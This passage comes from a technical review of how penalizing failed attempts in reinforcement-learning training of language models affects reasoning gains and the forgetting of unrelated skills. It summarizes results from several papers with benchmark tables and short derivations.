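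The 3B model, by contrast, kept calling the tool, but its calls became less reliable, which looks more like a loss of skill. Retries could explain part of the fall, because a model may well repeat an error it has just made, and each failed retry lowers the success rate. But even the first call failed about half the time in a test at step 500. The test problems differed from the training problems, so testing first calls at step 200 on the same test problems would help separate a loss of skill from an increase in retries.

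The search agents seem to have passed through both stages. At first their searches remained valid while the wording became less predictable, and later they produced nonsense. The nonsense doesn't prove that the model lost the underlying knowledge. To test this, researchers could give the collapsed model the beginning of a tool call and see whether it completes the call correctly. They could also retrain it briefly and measure how quickly it recovers, as Hetherington and Seidenberg did with the addition network.

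Much of the models' skill at using tools was also new. Before training, instructions to use Python lowered the 1.5B model's average accuracy from 21.0% to 5.5%, and the 3B model's from 31.6% to 20.2%. The models could already write some code, but they had to learn to combine it with their reasoning over several turns. The later decline may therefore be partly a loss of what reinforcement learning had just taught them.

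Tool calling is also part of the task that earns the reward, so later updates may repair damage to it. Unrelated capabilities don't affect the reward, so they lack the same chance of repair, and a decline in tool calling is not evidence about them. A model that produces nonsense may well have become worse at translation too, but the researchers tested their agents only on the kinds of task they had trained them for. Testing the same checkpoints on translation, before and after the collapse, would show whether that ability had also declined.

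## Training on only successes or only failures

Several groups have tested the effect of penalties more directly by training one copy of a model only on its failed attempts and another only on its successful ones, then comparing both with a copy trained on all its attempts. Penalties alone sometimes work very well, but the result depends on the model, the task and the length of training.

### Penalties alone can improve mathematics

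Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 problems in MATH, with eight attempts per problem. Success-only training gave each correct attempt a weight of +1 and ignored the failures. Failure-only training gave each failed attempt a weight of −1 and ignored the successes. A compromise, Weighted-REINFORCE, kept the full penalties and multiplied the rewards by 0.1. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent:

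| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The failure-only model never received a reward for a correct answer, yet it came within a point of GRPO on single attempts at MATH and kept all of the original model's pass@256. Success-only training lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, and the resulting model was already behind the original at four attempts per problem. The AIME results are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, and the failure-only model's lead over GRPO at 256 attempts comes from one of them. The GRPO and PPO runs also included a small KL penalty, unlike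 the other runs.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to how penalties redistribute probability. When a penalty makes a continuation less likely, the probability it loses goes mainly to the alternatives that were already most likely. Penalties also have little effect on tokens to which the model assigns a probability close to 1, and they stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

Their results with Qwen3-4B fit this account. The model can answer directly or reason at length first, and they trained it to answer directly. Failure-only training raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it could already reach by reasoning at length. Success-only training did not improve its accuracy.

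But the account understates how strong penalties are. Zhu and colleagues analysed the gradient of a token's probability instead of its logarithm, which makes the push on a rare token seem tiny. Their training loss divides that probability by its value at sampling, so on fresh data the gradient is the same as the logarithm's. The squeezing effect therefore still applies.

### Why the same expected update produces different models

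Success-only and failure-only training have the same expected update, so the gap in pass@256 must come from something other than the average update. Chance is one possible cause. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two methods that both always work. If a group of eight attempts splits five to three, success-only training raises the more common method's logit by 1 times the step size (5 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 1), although that method is no better. The split is uneven in 73% of groups. These updates average to zero, but they can still move the model away from one of the methods. With no failures, neither failure-only training nor GRPO makes any update here.

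Success-only training therefore keeps changing the model on problems it has already mastered. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (*Don't Let Gains FADE*, 2026) add that a model's correct attempts have more similar hidden states than its failed ones, so rewards keep pushing the model in the same few directions. Reusing data also weakens the equality. Zhu and colleagues updated the model four times on each batch of attempts, so the last three updates used slightly stale data.

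### Transfer to other benchmarks

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, tested whether the gains transfer. They started from two DeepSeek models that had learned to write long solutions through supervised fine-tuning, and trained them on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They calculated each attempt's GRPO advantage from the whole group, then dropped either the successes or the failures. The scores are single-attempt accuracy in percent:

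| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-STEM | GaoKao | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 28.80 | 62.73 | 23.59 | 15.70 | 44.18 | 81.79 | 41.32 |
| 1.5B, both | 36.35 | 71.07 | 26.93 | 18.02 | 49.84 | 84.88 | 44.92 |
| 1.5B, failures only | 34.95 | 68.77 | 26.30 | 19.68 | 54.39 | 84.03 | 46.10 |
| 1.5B, successes only | 34.01 | 69.48 | 23.80 | 19.82 | 48.37 | 84.29 | 44.07 |
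| 7B, none | 55.31 | 82.68 | 38.91 | 37.15 | 72.58 | 90.72 | 59.84 |
| 7B, both | 54.43 | 84.90 | 39.74 | 43.56 | 84.21 | 91.27 | 64.69 |
| 7B, failures only | 54.90 | 85.07 | 39.90 | 44.32 | 83.19 | 91.27 | 64.67 |
| 7B, successes only | 49.17 | 80.03 | 32.76 | 41.98 | 79.42 | 91.11 | 61.32 |

Mu and colleagues count the last four benchmarks as out of domain, although AIME 2025 and GaoKao are also mathematics tests. The 1.5B model's advantage from failure-only training comes entirely from GPQA and MMLU-STEM, which ask science and technical questions. For the 7B model, failure-only and standard training tied. Success-only training was the weakest method for that model on every benchmark, and on three of them the model scored lower than it had before training.

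Failure-only training also made the models harder to distract. The test prompts contained repeated instructions to add 1 to the answer or multiply it by 7, inside a block that the model was supposed to ignore. On these prompts, the 1.5B model averaged 45.35% after failure-only training, 42.35% after standard training and 39.66% after success-only training.

However, training on failed attempts can improve transfer without penalizing them. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning, which makes the attempts it trains on more likely, to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on correct mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B and another on incorrect ones. The two copies scored about the same on MATH500, a set of competition problems (78.0% and 77.6%). On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the copy trained on incorrect solutions scored 73.1%, compared with 61.0%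 for the other copy and 55.8% for the original model.

Tian and colleagues attribute this to the sound steps in failed solutions and to their greater variety. The solutions came from a different model, so the experiment is not the exact opposite of failure-only reinforcement learning. Still, it suggests that failures contain useful information whether training makes them more or less likely.

### The same model with a different outcome

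Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models for 300 steps each. Their standard method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the KL penalty and skips groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. Success-only training quickly lowered entropy and shortened the models' answers, while failure-only training kept entropy higher and made answers longer. The effect on accuracy depended on the model:

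- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either signal alone, and more with both. Failure-only training matched DAPO on pass@32 but did not beat it.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse with either signal alone and improved only with both. Failure-only training held up better than success-only training on problems outside the training set.
- Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without showing any work when it trained only on successes. When it trained only on failures, it made no steady progress and began to produce garbled text.

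The DeepSeek model is the same 7B model that Mu and colleagues trained on failures without serious harm. The results may disagree because Mu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run, which would hide a later decline, while Tang and colleagues describe accuracy over the course of training.

The size of the penalties may matter too. Tang and colleagues followed Zhu and colleagues in giving every failure the same penalty, even on problems that the model never solves. Penalties on those problems cancel on average and only add noise, whereas the group-based advantages that Mu and colleagues used are zero when every attempt fails. This may be why Mu and colleagues' 1.5B model could train on failures alone for at least 1,700 steps across three stages and still slightly outperform standard training on average (49.01% against 47.45% over ten tests).

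### When the model lacks the skill

If penalties work by shifting a model toward other answers it could already give, they should fail when those answers are bad. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?* with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model for 300 steps on either mathematics or logic puzzles, comparing DAPO with versions of it that dropped either the successes or the failures. The SynLogic test has puzzles like those in the training data, BBH has a range of multi-step reasoning tasks, and the Logic and Operation tests come from a benchmark of unfamiliar rules.

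| Model and test | Before training | Both | Failures only | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen, Logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 34.2 | 43.3 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 |

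Failure-only training nearly matched the standard method on Qwen's mathematics but taught neither Qwen nor Llama to solve SynLogic puzzles. Success-only training did teach both models to solve the puzzles, though less well than training on successes and failures together. Wu and colleagues conclude that failure-only training works when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k before training. However, Llama learned slightly more mathematics from its failures than from its successes, even though they had classed it as weak at it.

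Noise in the updates can explain most of this pattern. Suppose a fraction P of attempts succeed, and successes and failures have gradients of about the same size. The variance of the update is then roughly (1 − P)/P times as large with penalties alone as with rewards alone. Qwen's starting accuracy on MATH500, used as a rough estimate of P, gives a ratio of about 1.5. Its starting accuracy on SynLogic gives about 66, so failure-only training would need about 66 times as many attempts as success-only training to find the right direction equally reliably. Each penalty rules out one wrong answer to a puzzle, and most of the remaining answers are wrong too.

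Qwen may also have succeeded in mathematics because it had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 question, Qwen could complete the rest word for word in 40% of cases. But neither model could complete any of the Operation questions this way, and Llama still improved on those with failure-only training. Penalties can therefore work without memorized questions, although memorization may have inflated the mathematics results.

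### How failure-only training becomes unstable

Zhu and colleagues also found that accuracy declined noticeably when failure-only training continued for hundreds of steps. Weighted-REINFORCE did not have this problem, so even a small reward for successes seems to help. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, Weighted-REINFORCE averaged about a point higher than DAPO for each of the three models, including the one that produced garbled text when trained only on failures.

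Decugis and colleagues propose a mechanism that could produce such text. Penalizing a token the model wrote very slightly raises the logits of tokens so unlikely that the model never writes them, and rewarding one very slightly lowers them. These changes roughly cancel in ordinary GRPO because the advantages sum to zero, but in failure-only training they are all increases. They would still be negligible under plain gradient descent, but an adaptive optimizer such as Adam can turn tiny updates in a consistent direction into full-sized steps. Penalties can then raise the logits of many irrelevant tokens together.

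Decugis and colleagues varied the strength of penalties relative to rewards throughout training. Stronger penalties raised entropy, and when they were too strong, the model lost behaviour it had learned in supervised fine-tuning. Moderately stronger penalties helped, particularly in a 7B model, for which they used two to three times the normal strength. For a 32B model, they used only 1.25 times the normal strength. Part of a model's gain from penalties may therefore come from counteracting an excessive loss of entropy.

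Higher entropy does not always indicate healthy exploration. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, runs with higher entropy tended to have less varied outputs. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports that entropy rises in runs that are prone to collapse, and that removing the updates expected to lower entropy most hastens the collapse. Penalties also do not always raise entropy. In *BAPO* (2025), a looser clipping limit let more penalties on unlikely tokens into the update, which lowered performance and made entropy fall faster. Tang and colleagues found that stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered entropy.

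Stale data makes penalties more dangerous. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that penalizing stored failures can drive logits toward minus infinity. Tang and colleagues found that training with penalties also widened the numerical mismatch between the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights, and stronger penalties widened it more.

Training only on successes can also collapse, so removing penalties can create a different source of instability. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained without penalties lost its reward and most of its answer length within 20 steps. Models trained this way on an arithmetic puzzle also gave answers without reasoning, much like Qwen3-8B-Base.

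### What the tests say about other capabilities

These experiments are good evidence that penalties are often useful and that a model can tolerate many of them. They are much weaker evidence about unrelated capabilities, because most of the out-of-domain tests still reward step-by-step reasoning. None of them measures translation, perception or how well a model follows detailed instructions. The researchers also did not compare the probability of sound steps before and after training, or match the runs by how far each model had moved from its starting point.

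MMLU-STEM and GPQA require some factual knowledge, and scores on both rose with every kind of training that Mu and colleagues tried. But the 1.5B model started at 15.7% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Some of its later gain may come from finishing its answers or formatting them correctly, and that improvement could hide a loss of knowledge.

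In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a rare test outside mathematics and logic. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer open-ended medical questions and treated answers with below-average scores as failures. On one of their two test sets, the answers from the model trained only on failures overlapped most with the wording of the reference answers. However, a language model judge scored its reasoning at 0.544 out of 1, against 0.649 with GRPO and 0.783 with success-only training. When they trained on both successes and failures, with penalties five times as strong as rewards, the model earned the highest training reward but fluctuated late in the run. Because they trained and tested the model on the same task, even this experiment measures how well the model learned that task, not what it forgot.

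The closest result to forgetting in these experiments is Llama's drop on BBH from 38.6% to 34.2% after failure-only training on logic puzzles. When Wu and colleagues instead trained Llama with random rewards, which assign positive and negative advantages regardless of whether an answer is right, its score fell to 32.1%. Evidently, training that teaches a model nothing can damage it even when it doesn't specifically penalize failures. The second-order account of forgetting predicts this for noisy updates.

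## Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning on unrelated benchmarks

Most of the experiments that trained only on successes or only on failures tested the resulting models on reasoning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested a wider range of skills. They taught a language model chemistry with and without penalties for failed attempts, then measured how well it could still do other tasks, such as writing code and following instructions. The penalties had no visible effect on how much the model forgot, but the source of the training text had a large effect.

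### Four ways to learn chemistry

The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the questions came from SciKnowEval, a science benchmark. Four training objectives covered every combination of two choices:

| Objective | Source of the training answers | Penalizes wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the model itself | yes | little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | the model itself | no | little |
| SimPO | other models | yes | much |
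| Supervised fine-tuning | another model | no | much |

1–0 Reinforce trains only on successes, giving correct attempts an advantage of 1 and failures an advantage of 0. SimPO, a relative of DPO, trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on six benchmarks that have little to do with chemistry. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, MMLU tests academic knowledge, IFEval tests whether it follows precise instructions, and HumanEval tests programming. The researchers trained with many settings to compare the objectives at equal accuracy on the chemistry questions.

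GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce should match, as they do here, because their policy gradients have the same expected direction on any one prompt. Noise or stale data could still make their results differ, but these runs had little of either, since the model made 64 attempts per prompt and trained on each batch at most twice. Runs with fewer attempts and older data would be a harder test of whether the two methods match.

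The comparison between SimPO and supervised fine-tuning involves only a mild penalty, which fades once the model clearly prefers the correct answer. If d is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, the strength of SimPO's update to both answers is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(d−1)), which is 0.5 when d is 1 and about 0.02 when d is 5. Shenfeld and colleagues chose SimPO because directly penalizing the wrong answers' log-probability made training unstable, so the result doesn't show that strong penalties on other models' failures are safe.

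None of the four objectives trained on failures alone, so the test doesn't show whether the instability of failure-only training would harm unrelated skills. It also covered only one small model and one subject, and it averaged the six benchmarks into a single score. A 12-point loss on one benchmark would leave that average unchanged if the other five each gained 2.4 points.

Other experiments in *RL's Razor* compared only reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning preserved earlier skills better in mathematics, tool use and a simulated robotics task. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry also caused substantial forgetting in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not repeat the four-way test at those sizes.

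### Forgetting and KL divergence

To explain the result, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task:

average over prompts x of Σ_y p₀(y | x) log [p₀(y | x) / p(y | x)]

Here p₀ is the original model and p is the trained one. The measure requires no examples of the old tasks.

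The researchers tested this most thoroughly on a small image classifier. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit for an image of an odd one. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while GRPO rewarded any correct answer.

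Across about 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Runs with GRPO and supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve. A similar curve explained 71% of the variation in the language-model experiments. Other measures did worse on the image task:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to trained | 0.96 |
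| KL divergence, trained to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared-distance measure of outputs (L2) | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Hidden-state change (L1 and L2) | 0.52 and 0.55 |

The Fisher-weighted measure is the closest to the second-order account of forgetting. It gives more importance to changes in weights that matter for the old task, using Fisher information to estimate how strongly the model's outputs depend on each weight. Its modest score suggests that the second-order account is incomplete when training changes a network substantially. This is consistent with a similar experiment in which Kumar and colleagues found that the quadratic approximation broke down.

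Longer training can increase both KL divergence and forgetting, so a correlation between them doesn't prove that the divergence causes the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore calculated which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its original outputs, then used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. This caused less forgetting than GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a GRPO-trained classifier matched GRPO's balance of learning and forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't penalize failed attempts, so a model can retain old skills without those penalties.

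It remains unclear why a change in answers to the new task should predict damage to a different one. Shenfeld and colleagues found that individual updates causing more KL divergence on the digits tended to point more in the direction that raised the loss on clothing, but they don't explain why.

### Why on-policy training tends to stay close

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 to two correct answers and 0.6 to a wrong one. Discarding the wrong answer and rescaling the others gives 0.75 and 0.25. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one diverges least from the original, by −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. If the model instead learned from a textbook to give only the less likely correct answer, the divergence would be −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30.

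Shenfeld and colleagues built on this idea by treating policy-gradient training as repeatedly selecting the model's successful attempts and fitting the model to them. They proved that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the model with the smallest divergence from the original among all models that always succeed. Subtracting a baseline from the reward penalizes failures but leaves the expected update unchanged, so the argument applies with or without penalties.

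The theorem assumes that:

- There is a finite set of outputs, and each earns a reward of 0 or 1.
- The possible models form an exponential family, a set with a convenient mathematical structure, and each gives every output some probability.
- At least one of these models always succeeds.
- Each round fits the model to its successes exactly, or with errors that have a finite sum.

Taken literally, the second and third assumptions conflict whenever some output is wrong, because a model that gives a wrong output any probability will sometimes fail. The theorem is better understood as describing a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that neural networks don't generally form exponential families. The theorem is about minimizing the divergence of the trained model from the original, but their best predictor of forgetting is the divergence of the original from the trained model.

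Ordinary gradient steps also don't fit the successes exactly. Suppose training adjusts the logits of the three answers directly, in small steps and without sampling noise. The more likely of the two correct answers gains probability faster. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, the correct answers have probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.04, so their ratio has grown from 3 to about 24. The divergence from the original model is 1.02, compared with a minimum of 0.86 at that accuracy. On-policy training therefore stays much closer to the original model than training on the textbook does, but it doesn't reach the closest solution even in this simple case.

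Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* how learning someone else's wording can cause errors. In their simplified classifier, each answer can be expressed by several tokens in different styles, such as "4" and "four". Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to prefer its teacher's style, whereas reinforcement learning rewards every correct style. If the preference learned in fine-tuning is stronger for one answer than for the other, it can raise the favoured token's score enough to make the model choose the wrong answer on an old task.

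Supervised fine-tuning can provably cause forgetting even when every training example is correct. Reinforcement learning kept perfect accuracy from the same starting point, even though its updates also lowered the scores of wrong answers. The proof assumes that the model starts with perfect accuracy on the old task and no preference among styles. It also uses exact average updates, so it doesn't cover the noise from sampled failures.

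### Whether penalties protect old skills

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* that reinforcement learning updates the model selectively, with the strength of each update depending on how much the rewards for a prompt vary. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) also describes this line of work as crediting reward variance. Shenfeld and colleagues, who contrast their own explanation with that of Lai and colleagues, instead interpret the 2025 study as crediting negative examples for the advantage of reinforcement learning, which would mean that penalties protect against forgetting.

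Their argument uses a quantity called forgetting risk. For an update g, it is gᵀFg, where F is the Fisher information for the earlier tasks. They derive the approximation:

expected risk of a reinforcement-learning update ≈ variance of the reward × risk of a supervised update

If a model succeeds with probability P and rewards are 0 or 1, the variance of the reward is P(1 − P), which is at most 0.25. The derivation assumes that the size of an attempt's advantage is nearly unrelated to the attempt's effect on old tasks, and that the model's own attempts carry about the same average risk as the supervised answer.

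This formula gives no reason to think that penalties protect old skills, because it squares the advantage, which makes rewards and penalties both add risk. When P is 0.5, failures contribute half of the total. Lai and colleagues say that high reward variance dampens updates on uncertain prompts, but in their formula the risk is greatest when the variance is highest.

The formula also doesn't explain why GRPO forgets little. The paper's version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the variance. In the group with two successes and six failures, the average squared advantage is (2 × 1.73² + 6 × 0.58²)/8, or about 1, as it is for any group with both successes and failures. For 1–0 Reinforce, the average squared advantage is P. On a prompt the model solves 90% of the time, P is 0.9, ten times the variance of 0.09, yet 1–0 Reinforce forgot about as little as GRPO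 in the chemistry test.

### Learning seven tasks in sequence

Lai and colleagues' experiments are useful whatever the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads text and images, on seven tasks in turn. The tasks covered science questions, text in images, photographs taken by visually impaired people, everyday scenes, geometry, pathology and synthetic images. Their forgetting measure is the average difference between a task's final accuracy and its best accuracy during the sequence:

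| Training | Average final accuracy | Forgetting measure |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.0% | −10.4 |
| GRPO | 60.0% | −2.3 |
| RLOO | 59.6% | −2.1 |
| ReMax | 53.9% | −3.8 |

All three reinforcement-learning methods penalize failures. RLOO compares an attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt, and ReMax compares it with the reward for the answer the model produces by always choosing its most likely next token. These results show that a model can be trained with penalties and still retain its other capabilities fairly well. They don't show how the penalties affected retention, because the methods weren't also tested without them.

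The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high as the GRPO runs and learned some tasks better. On the pathology questions, supervised fine-tuning finished at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%. Some of the difference in forgetting may therefore come from how much each method changed the model.

Lai and colleagues also tested the final models on three benchmarks outside the training sequence. MMMU has college-level questions with images, MMLU-Pro has academic questions in text, and POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not in an image. They asked the model either to reason before answering or to answer directly. The scores are percentages:

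| Benchmark and prompt | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | ReMax | GRPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, reasoning | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| MMMU, direct | 48.7 | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 35.4 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct | 40.0 | 30.1 | 42.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| POPE, reasoning | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 85.2 | 74.2 |
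| POPE, direct | 82.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 87.6 |

GRPO improved every score, but reinforcement learning did not always preserve general skills. ReMax lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro when the model reasoned first, and GRPO without its KL penalty lost 12.4 points on POPE. Both scores rose when the model answered directly. The models evidently still had much of the necessary knowledge or perception, but after training, reasoning led them to wrong answers.

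ReMax resembles failure-only training when the model's most likely answer is correct. Ignoring any reward for formatting, another correct attempt then has an advantage of 0 and a failed attempt has an advantage of −1. If the most likely answer is wrong, only successes affect the update. This could make penalties more disruptive on prompts the model has nearly mastered, but testing that would require a run without the penalties.

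Without the KL penalty, training also became unstable on the last three tasks, and Lai and colleagues had to restart it from earlier checkpoints. Average accuracy on the seven tasks was still 59.5%, almost the same as with the penalty. A model that retains its training tasks well therefore may not retain its other skills well.

### Removing the baseline

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, used larger models than the chemistry test did and came close to removing the penalties. They compared GRPO with a version of REINFORCE that had no baseline and gave a reward of 1 for correct attempts and 0 for failures, so failures had no direct effect on the reward part of its update. They trained models on instruction following (IFEval), academic questions (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), then tested them on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics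 and two safety benchmarks.

Each cell in this table gives the gain on the training task followed by the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
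| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

In the first row, where the two methods learned about the same amount, GRPO lost less than half as much as REINFORCE. If penalties were a major cause of forgetting, GRPO should have lost more. One possible reason for REINFORCE's larger loss is the noise that success-only training adds on problems the model has already mastered. The Countdown results are less informative because REINFORCE learned much less than GRPO.

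Reinforcement learning also largely preserved conversational ability. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended responses, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning. Qwen's win rate fell from 36.5% to 0.4% with supervised fine-tuning and to 34.6% with reinforcement learning.

### How fresh the training text must be

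Chen and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train models on only their own correct answers, and varied how often the models generated new ones. Generating all the answers before training caused severe forgetting. One small Llama model trained this way on MMLU questions lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data caused little or no forgetting in two Qwen models. None of these supervised runs penalized wrong answers, so the difference is good evidence that fresh data protects old skills even without penalties.

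A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests one reason why on-policy training, which uses the model's own samples, can preserve old skills better than supervised training. The simulation represented a model's old and new skills as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. Supervised training moved probability away from the old peak to fit the new examples, whereas on-policy training could shift the new peak and leave the old one largely intact. This protection weakened when the new task was far from anything the model already did. When the model's distribution had only one peak, on-policy training caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training.

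Their results give weaker support to the KL law. Across all their smaller models, methods and training tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. On MMLU, the small Llama model diverged less when it trained on its own original answers than when it trained on another model's (39.3 against 48.4), but it forgot more (34.6 points against 28.9). Combining tasks may have weakened the correlation, since the divergences for Countdown were often more than ten times those for the other tasks, but that can't explain the reversal within MMLU.

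### What changes inside the model

A benchmark score can fall because a model changes how it formats its answers, so researchers have also compared models' internal states. Shenfeld and colleagues gave their models random paragraphs from Wikipedia and measured how closely the relationships among the hidden states matched those in the original model. The similarity score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, though both methods reached similar accuracy on the new task. This suggests that reinforcement learning disturbed the processing of unrelated text less, but the comparison doesn't test whether penalizing failed attempts affected the result.

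In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. They used the same 3-billion-parameter model, science benchmark and six retention benchmarks as *RL's Razor*. To find the heads involved in answering chemistry questions, they replaced some heads' activity with activity from an altered question and looked for a set that changed the answer to fit the altered question.

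In the original model, this set contained 297 heads, 51.6% of the total. The supervised model's set included about 52% of those heads, compared with about 46% expected by chance, and the reinforcement-learning model's included about 68%, compared with about 51%. The chance levels are high because each set covers about half the model's heads. The gap between the two methods is still substantial, but the result for reinforcement learning is less impressive than 68% might suggest. Repeating the search on the original model would show how much the selected heads vary without further training.

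Rojas Nunez and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model forgot less even though its outputs on the retention benchmarks had diverged further from the original model's. Larger changes in outputs on old tasks therefore need not mean worse performance. This doesn't directly contradict the KL law, which measures divergence on the new task. They applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison is not between two separate methods.

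They also searched for attention heads used in chemistry, not in unrelated skills such as coding. To test whether penalties damage the heads used in those unrelated skills, researchers would need to identify those heads before training, then compare GRPO with and without penalties.

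## Capabilities lost over whole training runs

Language models usually forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, but they can still forget a great deal. Researchers have found substantial losses when they tested more skills, chose less familiar tasks or tracked individual problems through training. Nearly all of them penalized failed attempts in every reinforcement-learning run, so their results show how much a model can lose but rarely whether the penalties caused the loss.

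### A collapse behind a flat average

Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL, a model that reads text and images, at three sizes (2, 4 and 8 billion parameters). Each run lasted 600 steps and used one of three tasks: planning a route across a grid (Navigation), answering multiple-choice questions about medical images (MedBookVQA) or solving visual puzzles (Puzzle). They then tested the models on ten other benchmarks. GRPO raised the 2B model's accuracy on Navigation from 3.5% to 70.8%, with these effects elsewhere:

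| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBenchQA (counting objects) | 82.5 | 49.1 | −40.5% |
| DocVQA (reading documents) | 68.6 | 59.4 | −13.4% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 58.4 | 52.5 | −10.1% |
| CharXiv (describing charts) | 60.8 | 57.4 | −5.6% |
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions) | 48.4 | 48.7 | +0.6% |
| CharXiv (reasoning about charts) | 28.0 | 28.8 | +2.9% |
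| MathVerse (mathematics) | 37.4 | 42.7 | +14.2% |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 56.0 | 64.2 | +14.6% |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 21.1 | 24.3 | +15.2% |
| MMStar (general questions about images) | 46.7 | 59.0 | +26.3% |

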